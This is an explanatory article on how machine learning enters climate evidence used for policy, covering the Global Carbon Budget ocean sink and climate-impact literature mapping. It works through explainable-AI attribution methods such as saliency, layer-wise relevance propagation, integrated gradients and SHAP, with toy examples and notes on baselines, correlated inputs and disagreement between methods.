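# Trust, transparency and explainable machine learning in climate science used for policy

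## Where does machine learning enter climate policy, and what does it mean to explain it?

Machine learning is a family of methods in which a computer program learns rules from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Climate scientists use it to imitate slow models, fill gaps in measurements and sort research papers. Some of the results become part of the evidence that governments read when they set emission targets or plan flood defences, often through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for them. A learned rule may consist of millions of numbers that have no physical meaning individually, and most of the people who rely on the result did not build the model. Researchers have therefore developed methods, known as explainable AI (XAI), for showing what a model's output depends on.

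### Physics-based models and the judgement inside them

Most projections of future climate come from physics-based models. Such a model divides the atmosphere and ocean into a grid of boxes and stores values such as temperature, pressure, moisture and wind for each box. It uses the laws of motion and the conservation of mass and energy to calculate how those values change over a short step, typically a few minutes to half an hour, and repeats the step until it has covered a century or more. The user supplies the external inputs, most importantly greenhouse gases. Policymakers use results such as the difference between the climate simulated with high emissions and the climate simulated with low emissions.

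Projecting the climate is a different task from forecasting the weather. Next week's weather depends mostly on the state of the atmosphere today, while a projection for 30 years ahead depends more on the heat stored in the ocean, changes to the land surface and the carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air. The Royal Statistical Society calls these boundary conditions in *CCTF publish new explainer*. According to *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026), the aim is to estimate how the statistics of the Earth system shift under conditions that mostly lie outside the observed record.

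The boxes are commonly around 100 kilometres wide, so a fair-weather cloud, which may be one kilometre across, is too small for the model's equations to follow. Modellers instead use a formula, called a parameterisation, that estimates the combined effect of all the clouds in a box from the box's average temperature and humidity. Several formulas are defensible, and each contains constants that measurements determine only loosely. Modellers adjust ("tune") those constants until the simulated climate resembles the real one in the respects they care about most. These choices matter because clouds, according to Quanta Magazine's *Climate Physicists Face the Ghosts in Their Machines* (2026), are the factor that makes it hard to tell how hot the planet will get.

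Scientists also make judgements after the models have run. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a yearly account of where emitted CO2 goes, averages ten computer models of the ocean and then raises the average by 10 per cent, because measurements in the ocean's interior and in the air indicate that the models underestimate how much carbon the ocean takes up. Its supplement (Friedlingstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the range of ±0.7 billion tonnes of carbon a year for emissions from land-use change as a "best value judgement". A machine-learned result is therefore an alternative to physics-based results that already contain approximations and choices. With the physics-based approach, though, a physicist can read a parameterisation, name the process each term stands for, and argue about it.

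### Where learned models come in

| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Who uses the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator | Past runs of a slower model, then a new scenario or setting | A fast estimate of what the slower model would have produced | Modelling groups that need more runs than they can afford |
| AI climate model | Reanalysis or model output for training, then a starting state and outside conditions | A simulated sequence of atmospheric or ocean states | So far, mainly researchers testing the models |
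| Learned small-scale component | Average conditions in a grid box | The effect of clouds or turbulence on that box | Developers of the surrounding climate model |
| Downscaling | A coarse projection plus local facts such as terrain | Local rainfall, wind or temperature | Planners and assessors of local hazards |
| Gap filling | Scattered measurements plus quantities known everywhere | A complete map | Compilers of climate records and budgets |
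| Literature sorting | Abstracts, some of which people have labelled | A list of relevant studies with topics and places | Authors of scientific assessments |

Emulators are most widely used in climate modelling itself. In *AI and climate modeling update*, the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2026) reports continued success in using them to tune models, fill in scenarios that nobody ran, trace observed changes to their causes, and enlarge ensembles, which are sets of parallel simulations that show the range of possible outcomes. He links this success to scientists' ability to check an emulator directly against the physics-based model it copies.

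AI climate models overlap with emulators, and Schmidt files the best-known ones, ACE for the atmosphere and Samudra for the ocean, under that heading. Many share a design with AI weather models, which Beucler and colleagues write down in one line:

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + f(x(t), x(t − Δt), …)

Here x is the state of the atmosphere, Δt is a step of often 6 to 12 hours, and f is the learned function that gives the change over one step. The program feeds each result back in to compute the next step. These models are usually trained on ERA5, a reanalysis, which is a gridded reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based forecast model. The learned models therefore still depend on physics-based ones for their training data and usually for their starting conditions. Schmidt does not yet count any of these emulators as a real climate model, because they do not respond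 to added CO2 or to most other outside influences apart from sea-surface temperature, and a joint benchmark has found their behaviour over a uniformly warmer ocean mostly unreliable.

Hybrid climate models keep the physics-based core but replace small-scale components, such as the cloud formula, with networks trained on finer simulations. Progress has been slower than many expected. Schmidt says this is because old Fortran code is awkward to join to Python components, and because the learned parts become unstable or return nonsense more often than standard parameterisations do. He describes most of these hybrids as experimental.

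Machine learning comes closest to local decisions in downscaling, which estimates local climate from the output of global models. A town planning its drains needs rainfall for one valley, but a global model gives an average over a whole region. Rasmus Benestad, writing on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2026), thinks the biggest problem with machine-learning downscaling is perhaps that the training data do not represent a warmer climate. He also fears that administrators will use it to replace older methods, even though the two make different assumptions and would be better used together.

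Two newer uses do not fit the table well. The first is agentic AI, which has begun to work on the models' source code. Columbia Climate School's *Event Recap* (2026) describes agentic AI as systems that plan, write and run code and revise their own results with limited human oversight. Schmidt points to a preprint from August 2026 in which Koldunov and colleagues used agents to translate a full ocean model into a framework for graphics processors without compromising the physics. The result is still a physics-based model. The second use is drafting reviews of research with language models. The Star's *AI 'scientists' help human ones answer urgent climate questions* (2026) describes a trial led by Google DeepMind in which more than a dozen scientists and the Gemini model reviewed 79 papers on the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents. The review took 46 person-hours,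 roughly a tenth of the usual time, and went through 104 revisions. Gemini supplied 42 per cent of the final text, under substantial human oversight. *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, by Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, points out that the IPCC has its own choices to make about such tools.

Machine learning is much further along in weather forecasting than in climate modelling. In *Experts*, Tandon (2026) asked ten specialists about AI for the publication Carbon Brief. William Collins of the University of East Anglia notes that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) now officially issues AI forecasts alongside its traditional ones. Collins and Doug McNeall of the UK Met Office both see this success as hard to repeat for climate because there are no observations of the future to train on. McNeall prefers to emulate or speed up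 existing models, which keeps the physical understanding behind them. As of late 2026, learned models are routine in weather forecasting, common as emulators, and experimental inside climate models. The clearest documented ways that machine learning enters policy evidence are two less conspicuous uses, gap filling and literature sorting.

### Two cases in the evidence

The Global Carbon Budget is a piece of bookkeeping. Carbon that people emit has to go somewhere, so its authors estimate each flow separately and see how nearly the account balances:

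imbalance = fossil emissions + land-use emissions − (growth in the atmosphere + ocean sink + land sink)

Machine learning enters mainly through the ocean sink, the net amount of CO2 that the ocean takes up. Ships and other platforms measure CO2 in surface water along their routes, which leaves most of the ocean blank at any given time. A neural network learns how those measurements vary with quantities known almost everywhere, such as surface temperature, and then fills in the blanks. A further formula, which depends on wind, converts the completed map into a flow of carbon between air and sea. The 2025 edition uses nine such data products, and Friedlingstein and colleagues' supplement classes five of them as neural networks. From 1990 onwards, the published figure is

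ocean sink = ½ × [1.10 × (average of ten ocean models) + (average of nine data products + 0.14)]

in billions of tonnes of carbon a year. The 0.14 corrects for temperature differences near the water's surface, and the product average already allows for carbon that rivers carry to the sea. On these weights the five networks account for 5/18, or about 28 per cent, of the estimate.

That share matters because measurements are scarce in the most remote parts of the ocean. For 2023, the shared database held 33 sets of measurements from south of 50°S, and only four from the southern winter. The ocean sink is rated medium confidence, partly because the models and the data products show different trends between about 2002 and 2020. Earlier editions used a neural network to project the coming year's land sink, but it gave a large uncertainty and understated past variability. The 2025 edition replaced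 it with simple subtraction.

The IPCC has assessed the global CO2 budget in all its assessment reports, as Friedlingstein and colleagues record, so this machine-learned output has an established path to governments. The newest edition, *Global Carbon Budget 2026*, puts the ocean sink for 2025 at 3.2 ± 0.7 billion tonnes of carbon and finds that methods still disagree on the sink's average size and trend. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects the 0.4 per cent fall in fossil emissions that made the headlines. That figure belongs to a separate part of the budget, which relies mostly on energy statistics.

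The second case is *Machine learning-based evidence and attribution mapping of 100,000 climate impact studies* (Callaghan, Schleussner and colleagues, 2021), which used machine learning to find research on observed climate impacts, a literature now too large to review by hand. ("Attribution" in that title means tracing a change in climate to human influence, whereas in work on explanation it means dividing a model's output among its inputs.) The team's search of two databases returned 601,677 documents. They labelled 2,629 abstracts by hand and used them to train DistilBERT, a compact language model, to classify the rest by relevance, type of impact and the climate variable that drove it. A second program extracted place names. The team then laid the studies over a map of where human influence explains at least part of the trend in temperature or rainfall.

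The classifier judged about 102,000 documents relevant, with a range from 64,000 to 164,000. Its F1 score was 0.71. F1 combines precision, the share of selected papers that are relevant, with recall, the share of relevant papers that are selected. If the two were equal, 29 of every 100 papers on the list would be there by mistake, and the list would miss 29 of every 100 relevant papers. Callaghan's web companion to *Machine learning-based evidence and attribution mapping of 100,000 climate impact studies* notes that people found the sorting difficult too, which makes these errors less damning. Carbon Brief's guest article *What 100,000 studies tell us about climate impacts around the world* adds that nobody filtered the papers for quality. The map informs policy less directly than the carbon budget does, because it helps the people who write assessments find studies. Callaghan and colleagues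 call the procedure "no substitute for careful assessment by experts".

### Disclosed, understood, trusted

Transparency here means disclosing the data, code, trained model and procedure so that others can inspect the work and repeat it. Callaghan and colleagues did part of this by placing the data behind their map in a public repository. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand the model and its parts directly. The carbon budget includes a model that is relatively easy to interpret. Friedlingstein and colleagues project the ocean sink for 2025 with a small neural network whose inputs are atmospheric CO2, fossil emissions and an El Niño index. They tried between two and five neurons. If they are arranged in a single layer, five neurons with three inputs would need only 26 adjustable numbers, and a reader could plot the output against each input and understand nearly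 everything the network does.

Anyone can download and run ECMWF's trained forecasting model, the AIFS, so outsiders can try to explain its forecasts. But they can inspect every number in the file and still not know why the model placed a cyclone where it did, or whether the reason would hold in a warmer climate. ECMWF's *Unlocking the black box* presents explaining the model as work still to be done.

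An explanation is an account of why a model produced a given output. *Applications of Explainable artificial intelligence in Earth system science* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines explainable AI (XAI) methods as those that give a particular audience insight into a model's internal logic, beyond its outputs. In the narrower sense, an explanation method is a procedure applied to a model after training. The resulting explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually does, but it may only look plausible.

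Trust is the willingness to rely on a result. It is warranted when the reliance matches how reliable the result is, so raising people's trust is not in itself an improvement. An official can trust too much, by relying on a downscaled rainfall map that fails in a warmer climate, or too little, by refusing an emulator that closely reproduces its parent model. Schmidt applies the same idea to emulators, writing that checks against the original model let scientists assign them the appropriate degree of confidence.

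### Who asks, and what they need to know

Demand for explanations is weaker than the volume of writing about them suggests. In a survey of geoscience papers that ECMWF summarises, 25.5 per cent mentioned AI and 6.1 per cent mentioned explainable AI (XAI). In natural hazards and surveying, explanation took priority only when paying users or funders required it. People who do ask for explanations want different things from them.

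A developer wants to find faults, so technical detail and unflattering results are welcome. The developer wants to know which input the model relies on and whether the forecast holds up without it. ECMWF specialists ask what would happen if a satellite suddenly stopped working, and have found that their results can stay robust when some observations are missing.

A scientist writing an assessment has to decide how much weight to give each result relative to others. That requires knowing the error range, where data are lacking, and whether several estimates are independent. For example, the nine ocean products apply different methods to the same database of measurements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among nine separate surveys would be, and bad data can affect all nine at once. The compilers of that database recently suspended or excluded 19 sets of ship measurements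 that had all passed quality control, including eight in which two temperature readings had been swapped.

Officials need to know whether a result is good enough for the decision in front of them, what would change it, and who is responsible for it, but they seldom need to know how the network works inside. Jesper Dramsch, a machine-learning specialist at ECMWF, wants AI to inform a trusted body that reviews the result and makes the final decision.

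People who live with the decision also need to know what the evidence shows about their own area, what it leaves out, and how to contest it. *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance* (Machen and Pearce, 2025) treats this need as a dilemma for democracies. The map of impact studies shows why they need this information. In low-income countries, 23 per cent of people live where the climate has changed at least partly through human influence but few studies document the effects; in high-income countries the figure is 3 per cent. Callaghan and colleagues interpret those gaps as a shortage of research. A resident could mistake a pale patch on the map for a lack of harm, and a ministry that allocated adaptation money by the number of papers would make the same mistake.

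## How do explanation methods work on a climate model?

An explanation method takes a trained model and one of its predictions, and returns a number for each input. For a model that uses a temperature map, it returns one number per grid cell, and researchers usually plot these numbers as a second map in which the brightest cells count as the most important. However, "important" can mean several things. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, divide the common methods into three groups by how they calculate the number.

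| Group | Methods | What the number for an input means |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Saliency | How much the output would change if this input changed slightly |
| Attribution with an implicit baseline | Input times gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation | This input's share of the output, measured from a reference that comes with the method, often zero |
| Attribution with a chosen baseline | Integrated gradients, Shapley values (SHAP) | This input's share of the difference between the output and the output for a reference that the user picked |

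Each of the five methods explains a single output number. Many climate models produce a map, so the user first has to choose which number to explain, such as the rainfall in one cell or the average temperature of a region.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a toy model with two inputs. Let a be the moisture in the air and b the strength of the updraught, both in arbitrary units, and let the predicted rainfall be

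f = 0.5a + 0.2ab

Moisture produces some rain by itself and more when the air is rising. An updraught in completely dry air produces none. At a = 2 and b = 3, the model predicts 1.0 + 1.2 = 2.2.

### Sensitivities

Saliency is the gradient, meaning the slope of the output with respect to each input:

saliency of input i = ∂f/∂xᵢ

In the toy model the slope for moisture is 0.5 + 0.2b = 1.1, and the slope for the updraught is 0.2a = 0.4. Adding 0.1 to the moisture would raise the rainfall by 0.11, and adding 0.1 to the updraught would raise it by 0.04. These numbers are not shares of the 2.2, so they need not add up to it.

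For a neural network, the computer finds the slopes by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer from the output back to the inputs. One backward pass gives the slope for every input. Training uses the same procedure, so the software already exists. Weather forecasters have long computed such slopes for physics-based models, using adjoint models that take a lot of work to write and maintain.

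Vonich and Hakim, in a study reviewed by Higgs and colleagues, ran gradients back through GraphCast, a learned weather model, to find which changes to its starting state would have improved its forecasts. These changes cut the ten-day forecast error by 86 per cent. Computing them requires knowing how the weather turned out, so forecasters could not have made them at the time, but they point to possible faults in the ERA5 reanalysis that supplied the starting states.

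*Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a use closer to local planning, in which González-Abad and colleagues computed saliency for three networks that downscale climate data. In one network, air temperature at four levels of the atmosphere had the highest total relevance for the temperature near the ground in North America, which is the kind of link a meteorologist would expect.

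A slope describes the model only at the point where someone measures it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the weakness with a model that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so saliency gives x no importance, even though only x could have raised the output. A soil moisture model would behave the same way once rain has saturated the soil, because slightly more or less rain would then make no difference.

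### Attributions with an implicit baseline

Multiplying each slope by the value of the input turns the sensitivity into a rough attribution:

input times gradient for input i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

For a straight-line model with no constant term, these products add up exactly to the output. For the toy model, the method assigns 2 × 1.1 = 2.2 to moisture and 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to the updraught. These total 3.4, but the prediction is 2.2. The extra 1.2 is the joint term 0.2ab, which the method counts twice, once for each input.

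The formula implicitly uses an input of all zeros as its baseline. An input close to zero gets little attribution however steep the slope, and what zero means depends on how the data were prepared. A grid cell at 0°C gets no attribution if the model works in degrees Celsius, but 273 times the slope if it works in kelvin. Many researchers standardise their inputs by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Zero then represents the average climate, which is often a sensible baseline but not the only possible one.

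Higgs and colleagues show how far a sensitivity and an attribution can diverge. They trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations for convection that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 and that became the standard small example of chaos. The system's state circles one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. Near the crossing, two of its three variables are close to zero, and a slight change in either can decide which lobe comes next. Saliency for those two variables is highest there. Input times gradient, though also calculated correctly, gives them low scores there because it multiplies the slopes by values near zero.

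Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) follows the connections inside the network. It treats the output as a stock of "relevance" and passes that stock backwards. Each neuron divides the relevance it receives among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. Let zⱼₖ be the contribution of neuron j to neuron k in the next layer, which is j's activation times the weight of the connection. The basic rule is

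Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ) × Rₖ

where the inner sum runs over every neuron that feeds k. The relevance that arrives at the inputs is the explanation. Apart from what constant terms in the network absorb, the total stays the same from layer to layer.

Users seldom apply the basic rule unchanged. Suppose a neuron's output of 2 comes from one contribution of +3 and another of −1.

| Rule | What it changes | Relevance sent back |
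|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | +3 and −1 |
| Epsilon (here 0.1) | Adds a small number to the denominator, so that the shares do not explode when contributions nearly cancel | about +2.86 and −0.95 |
| Gamma (here 1) | Gives extra weight to positive connections | +2.4 and −0.4 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 | Ignores negative contributions | +2 and 0 |

Ignoring negative contributions makes sense when someone wants to know which parts of a satellite image indicate a storm. For a temperature forecast, it leaves out everything that lowers the predicted temperature, and Higgs and colleagues advise against it for quantities that can be positive or negative. Hilburn and colleagues had good reason to ignore negative contributions because their network turns satellite images into simulated radar echoes, which cannot be negative, and they cared most about the strongest echoes.

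The rule also determines the baseline. In networks built from the common ReLU units, which output zero when their total input is negative, the basic rule gives much the same result as input times gradient and shares its zero baseline. Under the alpha-1-beta-0 rule, the baseline differs from neuron to neuron and doesn't correspond to any single input map.

Sundararajan and colleagues have a different objection to LRP. Because it depends on a network's internal connections, it can give different explanations for two networks that produce identical outputs for every possible input. This is a defect if the explanation is supposed to describe the relation between inputs and outputs. It matters less to a developer auditing one particular network, the purpose for which Higgs and colleagues think LRP is better suited.

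### Attributions with a chosen baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a remedy for slopes that go flat. The user picks a baseline input x′, and the method measures the slope all along the straight line from x′ to the actual input x:

attribution to input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′) dα

Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope for each input along the path by the distance that input has moved. In the toy model, the path from a baseline of no moisture and no updraught passes through the points a = 2α, b = 3α. The slope for moisture rises from 0.5 to 1.1, with an average of 0.8, so moisture gets 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The slope for the updraught rises from 0 to 0.4, with an average of 0.2, so the updraught gets 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The two add up to 2.2, the total change in the model's output from the baseline. In general, the attributions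 sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 evaluations of the gradient.

Shapley values are another way to divide a model's output among its inputs. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to share out the winnings of a cooperative game, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) used them as the basis for a family of methods called SHAP. The calculation starts at the baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and records how much the output changes with each switch. Because these changes depend on the order of the switches, the method averages them over all possible orders.

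The toy model has two. If moisture goes first, the output rises from 0 to 1.0, and the updraught then adds 1.2. If the updraught goes first, it adds nothing, and moisture then adds the full 2.2. The averages are (1.0 + 2.2)/2 = 1.6 for moisture and (1.2 + 0)/2 = 0.6 for the updraught, the same as with integrated gradients. For n inputs the formula is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

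Here S is a set of inputs other than i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and f(S) is the output when only those inputs have their actual values. The factor in front is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

The number of sets doubles with every input, so nobody can compute the sum exactly for a map with thousands of cells. Kernel SHAP estimates the sum from a sample of sets and works on any model. Deep SHAP calculates Shapley values for small pieces of a neural network and passes them backwards through it. Tree SHAP is exact, but only for models made of decision trees. Hunt and Harrison used Kernel SHAP on networks that reconstruct five centuries of monsoon rainfall from natural archives and rain records. They found which archives affected the estimate only nearby and which affected it across the region.

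Each method comes with a proof that it is the only one of its type with certain desirable properties. Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive attributions of their type with three properties: they sum to the output, they give nothing to an absent input, and an input's credit never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. Sundararajan and colleagues show that, among methods that add up slopes along a single path, only integrated gradients always gives equal credit to two inputs that play identical roles.

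The two methods can still disagree. Suppose a crop's growth equals the smaller of its water and nitrogen supplies, with water at 1 and nitrogen at 3. From a zero baseline, integrated gradients attributes all the growth to water, because water is scarcer at every point along the path. Shapley values attribute half to each, because the crop needs both to grow at all. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". The proofs establish which properties each method guarantees, but a user still has to decide which properties matter for a given question.

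### One temperature, several maps

The choice of baseline often matters more than the choice between these two methods. The baseline could be a day with the same updraught and half the moisture (a = 1 and b = 3) instead of a day with no moisture and no updraught. The toy model predicts 1.1 for that day, leaving a difference of 1.1 to explain. The whole difference is attributed to moisture, since the updraught is the same on both days. If the baseline is an equally moist day with no updraught, the whole difference is attributed to the updraught.

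| Method and baseline | Moisture | Updraught | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.1 | 0.4 | Not a division |
| Input times gradient | 2.2 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley, from a = 0, b = 0 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley, from a = 1, b = 3 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley, from a = 2, b = 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2023), in *Carefully Choose the Baseline*, demonstrated the effect in a network trained on climate simulations. They used 80 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100 from one physics-based model, CESM2, which differ only in their natural fluctuations. The network takes a map of one year's temperatures from a single simulation, with 10,512 grid cells, and estimates that year's global temperature averaged over all 80 simulations. This average is the part due to outside influences such as greenhouse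 gases, so the network has to ignore passing fluctuations such as El Niño to estimate it well. The team trained it on 70 simulations, and its average error on the other ten was about 0.07°C.

For the simulated year 2022 in one of those runs, the network estimated 15.4°C. The team then explained that single number against four baselines.

| Baseline map | Network's output for the baseline | Difference to explain | Where most of the credit falls |
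|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | About 0°C | 15.4°C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–80 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Land and ocean in the middle latitudes, including the Himalayas, eastern Asia and the Southern Ocean |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Most of the globe, above all the Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, the Southern Ocean and the North Pacific |

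When the baseline is a map of zeros, the explanation shows only that the tropics and subtropics hold a lot of heat, which is irrelevant to global warming. The 1850–80 baseline isolates the warming since then. The map for that baseline attributes almost none of the network's output to the high latitudes, although they have warmed strongly. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that temperatures there vary too much from year to year for the network to rely on them. An official who assumed that the bright areas had warmed most would be wrong about the Arctic. The map also does not highlight the strong El Niño in the simulated year 2025, which is consistent with the network having learned to disregard such fluctuations.

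Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they shared a baseline, and a network with twelve hidden layers instead of two gave very similar results. The differences between the rows therefore come from the baseline, and two explanation methods can appear inconsistent merely because their baselines differ. Mamalakis and colleagues found that geoscience papers typically did not discuss the baseline, although many tools set it to zero by default.

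This problem affects image classification less because the categories supply a comparison, such as "storm" rather than "no storm", whereas a prediction of 15.4°C has no obvious alternative. Higgs and colleagues recommend choosing the baseline to suit the question being asked and reporting it with every map. In their Lorenz-63 experiment, SHAP results resembled saliency when the reference was a set of real states close to the one under study, so an attribution becomes more like a sensitivity when the baseline is close enough.

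### Inputs that vary together

All these methods treat the inputs as if they could vary independently. Saliency measures the effect of warming one grid cell while its neighbours stay the same. Shapley values combine the actual temperature in some cells with the baseline temperature in others. Permutation importance, which Huang and colleagues describe as a popular way to rank inputs for a whole model, shuffles one variable across the data and measures how much the errors grow. The shuffling can pair January temperatures with July sunshine.

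Climate inputs are correlated. Neighbouring grid cells warm together, and warm air can hold more moisture. Varying the inputs separately therefore creates weather states that cannot occur, such as a heatwave that stops at the edge of a single cell. The training data contained nothing similar, so the model's output for such a state may be meaningless. These states are called "off-manifold", where the manifold is the set of states that can occur. Integrated gradients has the same problem along its path from the baseline to the input. For example, the midpoint between a map with a storm over Ireland and a map with a storm over Norway is a map with two storms at half strength.

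The toy model shows what can go wrong. Suppose that in the real atmosphere the updraught is always 1.5 times the moisture. Three different formulas then make the same prediction for every state that can occur:

f = 0.5a + 0.2ab

g = 0.5a + 0.3a²

h = b/3 + 2b²/15

Each formula gives 2.2 at a = 2 and b = 3. From a zero baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values both attribute 1.6 to moisture and 0.6 to updraught for f, all 2.2 to moisture for g, and all 2.2 to updraught for h. No test on real weather could distinguish the formulas, and a network could learn any of them. Each explanation is correct for its own formula, but a scientist who wants to know what causes rain can learn very little from any one explanation.

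*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) takes a model whose output depends on only one of two inputs and alters it in regions with hardly any data. Both versions have a test error of zero, but for more than half of the data points, ordinary Shapley values for the altered model rank the irrelevant input above the relevant one. Restricting the calculation to the region where data exist largely avoids the problem.

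SHAP explanations depend on how the software handles missing inputs. Lundberg and Lee define the output for a set of known inputs as the average prediction given those inputs. Computing that average requires knowing how the inputs depend on one another, so most software assumes they are independent and fills the gaps with values from unrelated cases. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) call this assumption untenable and show that it can produce incorrect explanations and hide a model's indirect reliance on an input. They propose either training a second model to fill the gaps with plausible values or learning the required averages directly.

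Respecting the correlations makes the answer stable, but it can also give credit to an input that the formula does not use. In the toy atmosphere, anyone who knows the moisture also knows the updraught, so each input gets half of the difference from the average prediction under all three formulas, even g, which does not contain the updraught. A developer looking for a fault probably needs the independent version, which describes the formula itself. A scientist studying rainfall may prefer the version that respects correlations, which describes which inputs carry information about the result, but it depends on assumptions about the joint behaviour of the inputs that, according to Higgs and colleagues, climate data rarely determine.

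Practical workarounds are cruder. Hunt and Turner, who studied the low-pressure systems that bring monsoon rain, removed inputs until no two had a correlation of 0.5 or more. That works for a list of variables, but on a map it would mean deleting most of the grid cells. Researchers can instead group cells that belong together, such as those along a weather front, and give the group one number. Taking the baseline from real states also helps. Nobody has yet measured how badly correlated inputs distort explanations of full-size Earth system models. Higgs and colleagues advise against applying unmodified SHAP or integrated gradients to large sets of strongly correlated inputs. Temperature maps like those in the experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues are inputs of this kind.

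### Surrogates and counterfactuals

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one, so that people can read the simple one instead. The best-known local version is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It makes many altered copies of one input, runs them through the complicated model, and gives more weight to copies close to the original. It then fits a linear formula to the weighted results and uses the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

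In the toy model, setting each input to either its actual value or zero gives four versions of the input, with outputs of 2.2, 1.0, 0 and 0. A straight-line fit with equal weights has coefficients of 1.6 and 0.6, which match the Shapley values. But the fitted line gives 1.9 for the actual input, while the model gives 2.2, because a straight line cannot reproduce the joint term. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that force the line through both the prediction and the baseline, and that recover the Shapley values for any number of inputs. Kernel SHAP fits a line with these weights, so it is also a kind of surrogate. LIME uses rule-of-thumb weights, which guarantee neither property.

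A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the inputs that would produce a chosen different outcome. To lower the toy model's rainfall from 2.2 to 2.0, the moisture would have to fall from 2 to about 1.82, or the updraught from 3 to 2.5. A planner may find this easier to use than a map of shares, provided the altered state could actually occur.

Climate scientists also use "counterfactual" to mean a world without human influence on the climate. Higgs and colleagues describe how Trok and colleagues trained networks on climate-model simulations, then held the weather pattern of an observed extreme event fixed and varied only the global temperature. This method uses the networks to explain the event, and the result depends on how accurate their estimates are for that weather pattern in a climate where nobody observed it.

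## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is right?

Forecasters can check a prediction against the weather that follows, but they have no observation of why a neural network made it. Most researchers therefore judge an explanation by looking at it, and accept it if the highlighted areas match what they already know about the climate. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, give a reason to distrust this test. If a network labels a photograph "cat" and the explanation highlights the ears, the explanation makes sense to a person, but the network may have relied on something else in the photograph, such as the sofa.

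A map that looks wrong is just as hard to interpret. Suppose the map indicates that a model's rainfall forecast for Ireland depends on yesterday's temperature in Peru. Either the explanation method has misdescribed the model, or it has correctly described a model that learned something false about the atmosphere. A developer would replace the explanation method in the first case and the model in the second. Researchers have tried several kinds of test, but some cannot distinguish these two faults.

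### When methods disagree

People who use several explanation methods soon notice that the methods can disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often met conflicting results. They wanted the methods to pick the same top five or ten inputs, in the same order and with the same sign. They did not mind if the raw numbers differed, since 24 of them thought numbers from different methods were not comparable. One interviewee described a refused loan for which a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

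The team then measured the disagreement among six methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods assigned the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. Disagreement was also greater for the loan data, which has 20 inputs, than for the defendants' data, which has seven. This suggests that disagreement could be greater still for temperature maps with thousands of grid cells.

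Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, not because any of them is wrong. On the defendants' data, input times gradient and integrated gradients consistently agreed with each other and disagreed with saliency. The first two methods divide the output among the inputs, while saliency measures how steeply the output changes as each input changes.

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people, about half of them from universities, and asked which they would rely on. When people saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7 per cent of the time it was on offer and input times gradient 7.0 per cent. About a third of the reasons they gave were about the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were about which explanation fitted their intuition. Fourteen people had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven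 of them used a personal rule of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

Climate researchers face the same choice between explanation methods. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, trained a network to tell which decade a map of annual temperatures came from. For a simulated map of the year 2068, Deep SHAP and the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gave opposite signs to some areas, including parts of the North Atlantic. A scientist could conclude from one method that those waters helped the network recognise the decade, and from the other that they hindered it.

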